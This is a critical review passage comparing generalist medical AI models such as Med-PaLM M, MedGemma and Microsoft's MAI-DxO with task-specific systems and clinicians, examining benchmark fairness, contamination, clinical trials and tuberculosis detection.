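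The record for summarising reports belonged to a clinical language model with 738 million parameters, less than a seven-hundredth the size of the largest Med-PaLM M. But its pretraining data may have included the test reports, and the Med-PaLM M researchers could not establish whether it had. Med-PaLM M did better than a similar model that had no clinical pretraining.

Genomic variant calling offers a cleaner comparison. Google's task-specific program, DeepVariant, trained on 2,633 times as many examples as Med-PaLM M, but the researchers also compared Med-PaLM M with a version of DeepVariant trained on the same examples. That version led by less than the full DeepVariant did. It scored 99.63 to Med-PaLM M's 99.35 on single-letter DNA changes, and 98.55 to 97.04 on short insertions and deletions, where Med-PaLM M was about twice as far from a perfect score. However, variant calling made up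 less than 2 percent of Med-PaLM M's training mixture, so the two models did not get equal training on the task.

The wins need the same scrutiny. In mammography, the earlier best of 64.50 was a baseline from *BenchMD* (Wantlin, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which did not present it as a strong mammogram reader. *BenchMD* tested whether one training method could work across seven kinds of medical data, from heart tracings to CT scans, without customisation for any of them. It tried five standard techniques and concluded that none did well on all seven, "leaving ample room for improvement". According to the Med-PaLM M paper, the mammography baseline used a vision model with 9.7 million parameters. Med-PaLM M had 84 billion, and its prompt also gave the breast's side and the viewing angle.

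The same paper opens by citing a much stronger competitor, a Google system with state-of-the-art results in breast cancer screening. That system's published scores could not go in the table because it does not grade images on the five-step scale. On mammography, Med-PaLM M beat a small model that nobody had tailored to mammograms. It is still unknown how Med-PaLM M would compare with a dedicated screening system.

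For questions about images, the comparison includes only earlier models that also write their answers freely. Many earlier systems instead choose from a fixed list of answers, and their scores count exact matches. The two kinds of scores are not directly comparable, so the restriction makes sense, but it excludes many task-specific competitors.

The test cases for X-ray reports also differed. Most earlier researchers used only frontal views. The Med-PaLM M team counted frontal and side views as separate cases and dropped any report whose findings section exceeded 800 characters. Long reports tend to describe patients with more problems, so dropping them may have made the test easier, while including side views may have made it harder. A 9-point lead is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the differences in testing make its exact size unreliable.

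Med-PaLM M was also much larger than most of its competitors, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the number of tasks it learned. Comparing it with published records therefore can't isolate the effect of learning many tasks. To do that, researchers would need to train one copy of the same base model on a single task and another on all of them, then test both on the same cases.

Most of Med-PaLM M's test cases came from the same datasets as its training cases. The comparison with earlier models is fair if they also trained on those datasets, but the ranking may not hold at another hospital. Wantlin and colleagues trained models on data from one source and tested them on data from the same source and from others. Models that started from random weights were nearly perfect on skin images from their own source, but were never the best on skin images from elsewhere. For lung nodules on CT,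 the technique that did best in most tests on data from the same source came last in every test on outside data.

The datasets that Wantlin and colleagues reserved as outside tests included PAD-UFES-20 (skin photographs) and CBIS-DDSM (breast abnormalities). Med-PaLM M was trained on part of each, so they were an easier test for it than unfamiliar datasets would have been.

### Newer models and newer competitors

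*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* lists the best external results for four of its ten new tasks. Five of the other six use Google's internal data, which other developers cannot test their models on.

| Task | Score | MedGemma 1.5 | Best external result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about patient records | Accuracy | 80.4 | 95.15–97.16 (GPT-4) |
| Locating anatomy on chest X-rays | Mean overlap | 38.0 | 30.7–34.4 (CoCa-CXR) |
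| Judging change between two chest X-rays | Macro-accuracy | 65.7 | 68.5 (BioViL-T) |
| Describing pathology slides | ROUGE-L | 49.4 | 49.8 (PolyPath) |

MedGemma 1.5 does better in one of the four comparisons. The first row compares it with GPT-4, which is a general-purpose model rather than a task-specific system. CoCa-CXR and PolyPath share several authors with MedGemma 1.5, so "external" here means a result from another paper, not necessarily from another company.

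The win is for drawing a box around a named anatomical structure in the chest, not for finding disease. The score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. Two boxes of equal size that score 38 percent share a little over half of each box's area. MedGemma 1.5 had trained on X-rays from the same dataset.

To judge change, the model compares two X-rays of the same patient and classifies a condition such as pneumonia as improved, stable or worsened. BioViL-T, a 2023 model designed to learn from X-rays taken over time, still leads MedGemma 1.5 on this task by almost 3 points. MedGemma 1.5 may have had too little relevant training because Google had removed mentions of change from its pretraining reports.

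On pathology slides, a 4-billion-parameter model that also handles X-rays, CT scans and laboratory reports scored within half a ROUGE-L point of a system built for pathology reports. This is the table's best evidence for generalist models, although Google had also used ROUGE-L as a reward during training.

Training a model on more tasks may lower its performance on earlier ones. Between the first MedGemma and version 1.5, scores fell from 72.3 to 59.8 on Slake-VQA and from 49.9 to 48.1 on VQA-RAD. Google attributes such losses to the trade-offs of adding new capabilities. It also notes that both tests score answers by word overlap with reference answers that have no standard format. The prompts changed between versions too, so these results alone cannot show that the new tasks caused the declines. Google recommends that developers who need the highest performance on a narrow task tune the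 model further, which would make the generalist a starting point for a task-specific model.

A task-specific model can also need less computation. To check one chest CT for 18 conditions, Google had to ask MedGemma 1.5 a separate question about each, whereas a dedicated CT classifier returns all 18 answers in one pass. The report compares MedGemma 1.5 with other generalist and general-purpose models on this test, but gives no score for a dedicated classifier.

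Developers have compared the two kinds of model most often on chest X-ray reports. *MedGemma Technical Report* collects published F1-RadGraph scores on a standard dataset. Among the generalist models, Med-PaLM M scores 26.7 and an early checkpoint of the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scores 29.5. Among the models built for chest X-ray reports, the first MAIRA scores 24.3 and MAIRA-2, from 2024, scores 34.6. The report warns that the test cases differ between papers. MedGemma also had to write both the findings and the overall impression, while the MAIRA models wrote only the findings. Google's next report gives the first MedGemma a score of only 21.9. That is 7.6 points below Google's earlier figure, a larger difference than the 5.1 points between MedGemma and MAIRA-2.

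Head-to-head tests, in which one team runs all the models on the same cases, avoid much of this trouble. *RadMatch* compares ten models on three sets of chest X-rays, and the models built for chest X-rays did best. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma came last on two of the sets. It wrote in the style of a chat assistant and added hedged findings that the radiologist's report did not support. A little tuning would probably fix the style, but the unsupported findings are a medical failure.

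On one of those sets, where most X-rays were normal, the choice of model hardly mattered. The fixed template made only 0.38 errors per report, and no model did significantly better. A test with so few abnormalities cannot show whether either kind of model reads X-rays well.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* gives a similar ranking on a different dataset, though the leader changes with the metric. CheXOne, another chest X-ray model, leads on F1-RadGraph with 0.238, against 0.208 for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma and 0.166 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The smaller MedGemma leads on an automated score for findings and diagnoses. The developers' own radiology model leads on a second version of that score, which they consider more reliable, with 73 percent against 61 percent for MedGemma. The developers have an obvious interest in that result, but CheXOne's lead over MedGemma on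 F1-RadGraph doesn't promote their product.

Individual cases show that both kinds of model make serious mistakes. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) covers emergency department patients. In one case, the generalist Lingshu missed a large pneumothorax that the other models described correctly. In another, the single-task model MAIRA-2 missed signs of possible fluid congestion in the lungs, and a CT scan then confirmed an abnormality. MAIRA-2 also compared a patient's X-ray with an earlier one without cause, much as Med-PaLM M had done, so a model built for one task can still learn this error from its training reports.

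### What a trial of a task-specific system can show

All of these comparisons use stored cases. Whether a tool improves their care matters more to patients, and randomised trials give the best evidence on that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run such trials.

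*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with help from the software's findings.

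*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns. Its developers trained and tested this task-specific system on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Med-PaLM M learned to grade mammograms using 16,000 images from two hospitals in Hanoi.

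The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and found before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, and the upper end of the interval was below that limit. The trial therefore showed that screening with AI was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that AI reduced interval cancers.

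Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was higher in the AI group (80.5 percent) than in the control group (73.8 percent). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. The radiologists also had fewer mammograms to read.

According to ecancer, screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 versus 262), but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have helped those women, or it may have led to treatment for tumours that would never have harmed them. Sensitivity rises in both cases. The gain in sensitivity appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, so harmless tumours are less likely to explain most of it.

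The trial shows that Transpara, a network with a single narrow skill, can improve a screening programme, and we can explain this result without assuming that the software does clinical reasoning. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so it does not show how well the software would do alone. It also did not include a generalist model, so it cannot show that a task-specific system is better than one. A generalist model's breadth is justified only if the model matches such tools at their own tasks or does useful work that they cannot do.

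By contrast, the papers on Google's generalist models Med-PaLM M and MedGemma 1.5 describe tests on stored cases. Radiologists also rated the reports that Med-PaLM M wrote. Neither paper includes a trial in which the model affected patients' care. Google says developers should not deploy MedGemma 1.5 without further clinical tuning, so any trial of it would test a tuned version for one particular use.

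*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports how Google's task-specific mammography system performed on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system found 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist to read the images. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3 percent compared with 95.2 percent. These sensitivities are not comparable with the Swedish ones, because the longer follow-up includes cancers that appeared much later.

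Google then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it influence care. The data from these sites differed enough from the earlier data that the team had to reset the threshold, the score above which the system flags a mammogram. Tests on stored cases had not shown that this would be necessary.

This kind of adjustment is harder with a generalist model that outputs text. In the CT and MRI tests of MedGemma 1.5, the model output "yes" or "no" for each condition, so a hospital with too many false alarms would have no threshold to raise. A developer could use the model's probability of the word "yes" as a score, but would have to check that it tracks the real risk for each condition at each hospital.

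## How do these models compare with clinicians?

Google compared Med-PaLM M with doctors on one task, writing chest X-ray reports. Most later comparisons used general-purpose models and written cases, so their results do not carry over directly to generalist medical models or to image reading.

### How radiologists rated Med-PaLM M

*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* compared Med-PaLM M with radiologists on 246 chest X-rays from the test portion of the MIMIC-CXR dataset. Four chest radiologists based in India served as raters, with one assigned to each case. The rater saw the X-ray, the reason for the examination and four versions of the "findings" section. A radiologist had written one version during the patient's care, and each of the three sizes of Med-PaLM M had written one of the others. The rater ranked all four by overall quality without knowing which was which.

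In a second exercise, all four radiologists went through every model-written report and marked what was wrong or missing.

| Author of the report | Ranked best of four | Preferred to the human report | Clinical errors per report | Omissions per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 37.14% | n/a | not counted | not counted |
| Med-PaLM M, 84 billion | 25.78% | 40.50% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Med-PaLM M, 12 billion | 19.49% | 34.05% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
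| Med-PaLM M, 562 billion | 17.59% | 32.00% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

If the four reports were equally good, each would rank first in about 25 percent of cases. The 84-billion-parameter model's report ranked first about that often, and the human report did so much more often. The models wrote three of the four reports and together took first place in 63 percent of cases, below the 75 percent expected if all four were equally good.

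According to the paper's abstract, clinicians preferred Med-PaLM M's report "in up to 40.50% of cases". They therefore preferred the human report in the other 59.5 percent, even against the best of the three models. With 246 cases, sampling error is roughly 6 points either way, which is too small to explain the human lead.

The largest model did worst on every measure, although the differences in errors and omissions are within the margin of error. It had no advantage here despite its much better exam scores, perhaps because it has the same vision encoder as the middle model. It also trained for fewer steps and tended to be wordy.

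The study's task was simpler than a radiologist's usual work. Med-PaLM M received one image per case, and the researchers excluded cases whose original report mentioned several views or an earlier examination. This was fair to the model, which could not describe images it never received, but the study cannot show how well the model would perform when comparison with an earlier image matters.

Only one radiologist ranked each case. The published rankings therefore cannot show how often a second radiologist would have chosen the same winner.

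The error rate is harder to interpret than the ranking. The average of 0.25 errors per report, or one for every four reports, covers mistakes about whether a finding is present, where it is and how severe it is. It excludes references to earlier scans that did not exist, which the researchers class as non-clinical, though a doctor who reads that a shadow is unchanged might decide not to investigate it. On the other hand, the paper's introduction calls all 0.25 errors "clinically significant", while its results section treats the significant ones as a subset, so the rate of errors that the raters considered significant should be below 0.25.

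The paper describes 0.25 as comparable to radiologists' error rate, but it takes the human rate from a different study of the same dataset. The four radiologists who marked the model's errors did not count errors in the human reports, which they had beside them, labelled as the reference. Seeing the reference may have led them to mark harmless differences as errors, or to overlook mistakes that appeared in both reports. The blinded ranking is better evidence because the same people judged both kinds of report under the same conditions, and they usually ranked the human reports higher.

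### The record of older models

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI in diagnosis, published between June 2018 and June 2024. The models were right 52.1 percent of the time on average. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 27.1).

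Non-expert physicians scored 0.6 points higher than the models, but the confidence interval runs from 14.5 points lower to 15.7 points higher. The models may therefore have been considerably better than these doctors, considerably worse, or about the same.

These results come from an earlier generation of AI models. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the studies, GPT-3.5 in 40, and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in 9. A few studies tested language models tuned on medical text, such as Meditron, but none tested a generalist medical model like Med-PaLM M.

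Only 17 of the 83 studies included physicians. Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or nobody outside the developer knew what was in the training data. A model that saw a case in training can recall the answer. The pooled data also showed signs of publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to print some results than others.

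### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Newer models have done much better against doctors on hard written cases. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the company's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built an earlier version, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult real cases for teaching. They turned each case into a game of questions and answers. The player, either a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding near the tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The player can then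 ask about the patient's history, order a named test or commit to a diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and gives out only what the player requests. If a requested test is not in the file, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it had replied "not available", so players could tell they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

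A second language model, the Judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the diagnosis would lead to largely the same patient management as the true one. Microsoft's own physicians graded a sample of the answers and mostly agreed with the Judge. When they disagreed, the Judge had usually been too strict.

The Gatekeeper replies in text, so a player who orders a CT scan receives a description of the findings. The benchmark therefore does not test image reading.

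Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is built on general-purpose models and is not a generalist medical model. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. Another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth questions expensive tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

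The table gives the 2025 results. Costs are estimates of what the visits and tests would cost in the United States.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

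Most of the lead over physicians came from the underlying model. Without a panel, OpenAI's o3 was almost 59 points more accurate than the physicians. Adding a panel with no budget limit raised its accuracy by another 3.3 points and lowered its costs, but only the cost saving was statistically significant. The panel helped weaker models more.

*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, according to the study's own data, much of the 2026 version's improvement also came from stronger underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

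The 2025 comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and in practice they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines, online textbooks or AI, because the published cases are easy to find. The physicians were asked to complete as many cases as possible in the study period, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. These conditions lowered their scores by an unknown amount, though even the best physician reached only 41 percent.

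The *Science* study removed one of these handicaps. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in that study, MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of the journal cases. Physicians were right on 22 percent without references and 36 percent with textbooks and online sources. Microsoft also added a set of more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

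The AI system led doctors without references by 61 points and doctors with references by 47. On the more ordinary cases, its lead was 33 points, which is still very large. The 61-point lead reflects how much one doctor can remember more than how well doctors diagnose the patients they usually see. The study also left out specialists and teams, who would normally handle the hardest cases.

Models may also have memorised published cases. Nori and colleagues withheld the 56 most recent cases from the development team, and most of these were published after the models' training data ended. The models did no worse on them, which is good evidence that o3 was not simply reproducing answers from its training data. Newer models may have been trained on those 56 cases, so an equally strong check of them would need more recent cases.

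The 2025 journal cases also included no healthy patients and no one with a minor complaint. A system that flagged serious disease in everyone would lose few points for it on such a test, but in a clinic it would lead to scans and biopsies for many healthy people.

### Real emergency records

In a *Science* study published on 30 April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a general-purpose model, on unedited hospital records. In published cases, an editor has already decided which facts matter. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the model worked from written documentation alone.

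One of the study's six experiments used 76 randomly chosen charts from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston. According to Hoodline (2026), the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in about 67 percent of cases at triage, when a patient has just arrived. Two physicians who reviewed the cases did so in about 55 and 50 percent. The people who scored the answers did not know which came from the model. The gap shrank as more of the chart became available.

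This is stronger evidence than a score on teaching cases, because the patients were a random sample and the records were as messy as usual. But the sample is small, and the difference between the model and the better physician is about nine patients.

The charts also contain the work of the doctors and nurses who saw the patient and chose which questions to ask and which answers to write down. If a nurse records that the pain spreads to the left arm, they have already done part of the diagnosis. The study shows what the model can do with that record, but a chatbot that questions the patient itself would have to gather that information first.

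The model's lead over clinicians was greatest at triage, when the least information was available. Knowing which diseases usually go with which complaints is especially valuable at that point, so the lead could come from very good learned associations. It could also come from reasoning well from few facts, and the accuracy figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A second 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, found that language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too soon when several were possible, according to M3 Global Research. A model can do this and still make better first guesses than clinicians on average. The harm falls on the minority of patients for whom the first guess is wrong, because nobody looks for the alternative.

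Brodeur told eWeek (*OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*) that a model may name the right diagnosis but also recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. That answer would get full marks if only the top diagnosis were scored.

### Tests built around daily work

Diagnosis is a small part of what clinicians do. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a set of tests that covers much more of their work. With help from 29 clinicians, its developers listed 121 tasks, including planning treatment, writing notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. They assembled 37 benchmarks to cover the list. Fourteen of the datasets are private, which keeps them out of future training data.

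The developers tested nine general-purpose models, all now old, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. They did well at writing clinical notes (scores of 0.74 to 0.85 out of 1) and communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89). They did worse at supporting clinical decisions (0.63 to 0.77) and worse still at administration (0.53 to 0.63). The models were consistently weak at calculating medical values from a patient's notes.

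The developers attribute this pattern to the models' strength in language, but part of it may come from the scoring. Many of the writing tasks have no single right answer, so a jury of three language models rates each response for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Billing codes are marked right or wrong, so a jury rating of 0.8 on a writing task and an accuracy of 0.6 on billing codes do not show that the model is better at writing than at coding bills.

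To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the responses. The jury's agreement with them was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The jury was therefore about as good a judge as another clinician. But the low agreement among the clinicians is a reason for caution about any study that relies on a single rater, as the Med-PaLM M ranking did.

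MedHELM also includes a small test of the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, a generalist medical model, and two small general-purpose models on the public benchmarks. On medical calculations, none of the three scored above 0.091. On Medbullets, a set of clinical knowledge questions, they scored between 0.192 and 0.406.

General performance was a poor guide to medical performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked at the 86th percentile in general rankings but at the 44th in MedHELM. Comparisons with clinicians are harder. Some of the 37 benchmarks came with human scores from their original papers, but those papers defined tasks, chose participants and scored answers differently, and MedHELM does not treat the human scores as directly comparable.

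Other developers have built simulated clinics, in which an AI agent works through a case in several steps. *AgentClinic* turns licensing-exam questions into conversations. One language model plays the patient, and the model being tested has up to 20 exchanges to question the patient and request measurements before it must give a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1 percent of cases correctly, compared with 54 percent for human physicians and 51.6 percent for GPT-4.

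That ranking puts physicians between the two models, but only three physicians took part, and their score has a reported uncertainty of plus or minus 28.5 points. This is too imprecise to place them above or below either model. The test does show that conversation is harder than a written question. GPT-4 scored 51.6 percent here, while models of its generation did far better when they were given the complete exam question, as Med-PaLM 2 was on MedQA.

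*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tests a medical agent called MIRA more broadly, using real hospital admissions. The reference for each patient includes the diagnosis, the examination findings, the tests doctors requested in the first 24 hours, the procedures and the medications, so an evaluator can check what the agent ordered as well as what it concluded. The weakness of this reference is that it records what the hospital did, so an agent would differ from it by skipping a needless scan as well as by forgetting a vital one.

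Ten physicians worked on MIRA's cases under the same conditions as the agent. Four were board-certified doctors with 7 to 11 years in practice, all from a German university hospital. The other six included a radiologist and ranged from a doctor who had just passed the licensing exam to a cancer and blood specialist with 15 years of experience. The phrase "matches physicians" could refer to any of the ten. Identical conditions also favor the software, because a doctor in a simulation cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague.

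### Do doctors or patients do better with a model?

None of the comparisons above measured whether patients recovered sooner or avoided harm. A model's accuracy when it works alone also doesn't show how well a doctor would do with its help, because the doctor might ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a study of that effect. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians first diagnosed 40 cases of rare disease on their own, then reviewed the same cases later that day with suggestions from a language model, which offered one main diagnosis and five alternatives. The researchers warned them that the suggestions might be wrong and did not let them look anything up between the two rounds.

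Any improvement in the second round may have come from the model's suggestions or from taking a second look at a difficult case. A control group that reviewed the cases again without the model would separate these effects. The researchers also chose the model after testing four candidates on these same cases, so it is likely to do worse on others. All the patients had rare diseases, for which a list of unfamiliar diagnoses is most useful. With ordinary patients, the same list might lead doctors to pursue diseases that almost nobody has.

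A randomised trial with a control group avoids the first problem. The Swedish mammography trial had a control group, and it showed that sensitivity can rise without a clear fall in interval cancers. According to eWeek, Brodeur and colleagues see their language-model results as a reason to run prospective clinical trials, which follow patients from the start, and to study how doctors and AI systems work together.

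Microsoft plans a prospective study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, according to EconoTimes. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The study will show whether the system can collect a usable history from a sick person, a task the Gatekeeper made easy. Because it will compare diagnoses, it won't show whether patients do better with the system. To test that, researchers would have to let the system influence the care of some patients and not others.

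### Accuracy and reasoning

A model that diagnoses as accurately as a doctor may still reach its diagnoses differently. The Microsoft results show how large the difference can be.

The AI systems' advantage comes partly from knowledge. Nori and colleagues argue that frontier models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and that no single doctor could master everything in the journal's cases. This fits the finding that a doctor's success varies from case to case. When Microsoft let physicians consult references, their accuracy rose from 22 to 36 percent. Their reasoning ability presumably stayed the same, so the 14-point gain came from knowledge they had lacked.

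Some of the remaining 47-point gap could also come from differences in knowledge, because references help only doctors who already suspect roughly the right diagnosis. The rest could reflect better choices about what to ask and which tests to order, which would be closer to what clinicians mean by reasoning. A comparison with specialists working on cases from their own fields would reduce the difference in knowledge and make the rest of the gap easier to interpret.

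Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on the purpose. In a village clinic with one doctor and no specialist within reach, it matters whether the system does better than that doctor. Someone who wants to know whether the system reasons like an expert should compare it with experts.

The comparison of o3 with and without the panel comes closest to separating accuracy from reasoning. When the two disagreed, the researchers found that o3 alone often seemed stuck on its first diagnosis and ordered tests that were reasonable but not very informative. The panel more often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and revised it.

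One of these patients was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered from the first round that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

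The researchers picked such examples after the fact, so they do not show how often this happened. The panel's approach also came from its designers, who had told one member to look for contrary evidence. A model that follows a doctor's method when instructed to may not use it otherwise.

Over all 304 cases, the two approaches had nearly the same accuracy, 78.6 and 81.9 percent, but the cost of the tests they ordered differed by more than $3,000 per case. A benchmark that recorded only the final diagnosis would not have shown this difference in cost.

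## Can they do medical tasks they were not trained on?

It is hard for a model to do a task it was not trained on by association alone. Suppose a model has learned from X-rays what a cavity in the lung looks like, and from medical text that cavities near the top of the lung suggest tuberculosis. If it can combine the two, it should recognise tuberculosis on an X-ray even if no X-ray in its training was labelled with that diagnosis. But success is evidence of more than association only if the task is really new, which is debatable for most published tests.

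### Tuberculosis

*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* tested whether Med-PaLM M could detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The model had trained on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, but without tuberculosis as a label. For the test, it was given 138 frontal X-rays from a different collection, from Montgomery County, of which 58 showed signs of tuberculosis and 80 were normal. The prompt included a worked example in words, with no image. The paper compares Med-PaLM M with an ensemble (several image classifiers with pooled outputs) trained on the Montgomery X-rays themselves.

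| Method | Correct out of 138 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "normal" | 80 | 57.97% |
| Med-PaLM M, 12 billion | 120 | 86.96% |
| Med-PaLM M, 84 billion | 114 | 82.60% |
| Med-PaLM M, 562 billion | 121 | 87.68% |
| Trained ensemble | n/a | 92.60% |

All three sizes did far better than a program that always answers "normal", so they were using the images. The 95 percent confidence interval for the largest model is roughly 82 to 93 percent, which is too wide to rank the three sizes or to say how far they trail the ensemble. The ensemble's 92.60 percent also doesn't correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 138, so its developers probably scored it differently.

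The largest model has a far bigger language model than the smallest and scored much higher on US licensing-exam questions (69.68 against 29.22 percent), but it classified only one more X-ray correctly. If the answers came from combining knowledge about tuberculosis with the image, the one with far more medical knowledge should have done noticeably better. In a sample this small, chance could hide an advantage of a few points, but probably not a large one.

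A simpler explanation is that all three models recognised abnormal lungs. This was enough to pick out the tuberculosis cases because every patient without the disease had a normal X-ray. Med-PaLM M had already learned to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones, since one of its training labels was "no finding".

Tuberculosis may not have been new to Med-PaLM M either. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste et al., 2025) used software to search the MIMIC-CXR reports and found enough mentions of tuberculosis to make it one of 45 labels. The model may therefore have trained on reports that named the disease, and it almost certainly trained on descriptions of its signs, such as scarring at the top of the lungs.

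Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested whether such models detect tuberculosis or just illness. One of their four models was MedSigLIP, the vision encoder Google built for MedGemma. Each model compares an X-ray with written descriptions of tuberculosis and of its absence, and scores the X-ray by which description it matches more closely. On the same 138 Montgomery X-rays, MedSigLIP had an AUC of 97.6 percent.

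The researchers then had each model rank 200 tuberculosis X-rays from another collection, TBX11K, against 800 X-rays of healthy people. They repeated the test against 800 X-rays of people with other illnesses.

| Model | Trained on | AUC against healthy people | AUC against other sick people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | Medical images of many kinds | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| CheXficient | Chest X-rays | 86.5% | 72.5% |
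| BioMedCLIP | Figures from biomedical papers | 87.2% | 61.1% |
| OpenCLIP | General web images | 60.2% | 52.7% |

A third collection, from two Vietnamese hospitals, has labels for the other diseases. MedSigLIP's AUC for tuberculosis there was 91.8 percent against X-rays with no finding, but 33.1 percent against those with pneumonia and 38.0 percent against those with lung tumours. An AUC below 50 percent means that an X-ray with pneumonia usually got a higher tuberculosis score than one with tuberculosis.

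The score probably reflects how abnormal the lungs look. The wording of the descriptions may have contributed, since one of the four for a patient without tuberculosis began "a normal chest x-ray". Tuberculosis and pneumonia can look alike, and the labels record radiologists' impressions, not laboratory results, but confusing two similar diseases should pull the AUC towards 50 percent, not far below it.

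Med-PaLM M is a different model, so it may not fail in the same way. The Montgomery X-rays cannot show whether it would, because they include no patients with other lung diseases.

Akhtar and colleagues also report a result that favours broad training. They trained a conventional image classifier on TBX11K alone, and its AUC was 99.9 percent on other X-rays from that collection but only 62.9 percent on the Montgomery X-rays. MedSigLIP, without that training, scored 97.6 percent on the Montgomery X-rays. The classifier had apparently learned features of TBX11K that were of little use elsewhere. However, the researchers tried only one training recipe, and MedSigLIP's training data are partly private, so outsiders cannot rule out that they included the test images.

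The models ranked X-rays well, but their thresholds were not dependable on new datasets. The researchers set each model's threshold to catch 95 percent of tuberculosis cases in the TBX11K training images, then applied it unchanged to four other sets of X-rays. The models still caught 95 percent of cases in only 4 of the 16 tests.

### A second view and a written explanation

Med-PaLM M trained on one image at a time, so writing a report from a frontal and a side view together counted as a new task. The 84-billion-parameter model scored 50.54 percent with two views and 53.56 percent with one on micro-F1-14, which measures report content over 14 findings. On F1-RadGraph, it did slightly better with two views, scoring 28.30 percent compared with 26.71 percent with one.

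The model handled the new format, but the format was only slightly different from what it had trained on. It had seen frontal and side views separately, each paired with the same report, and its base model, PaLM-E, could already take several images in one prompt. The two-view cases were only a subset of the patients, so the scores do not show whether the second image helped. Running the same cases without the side view would have tested this.

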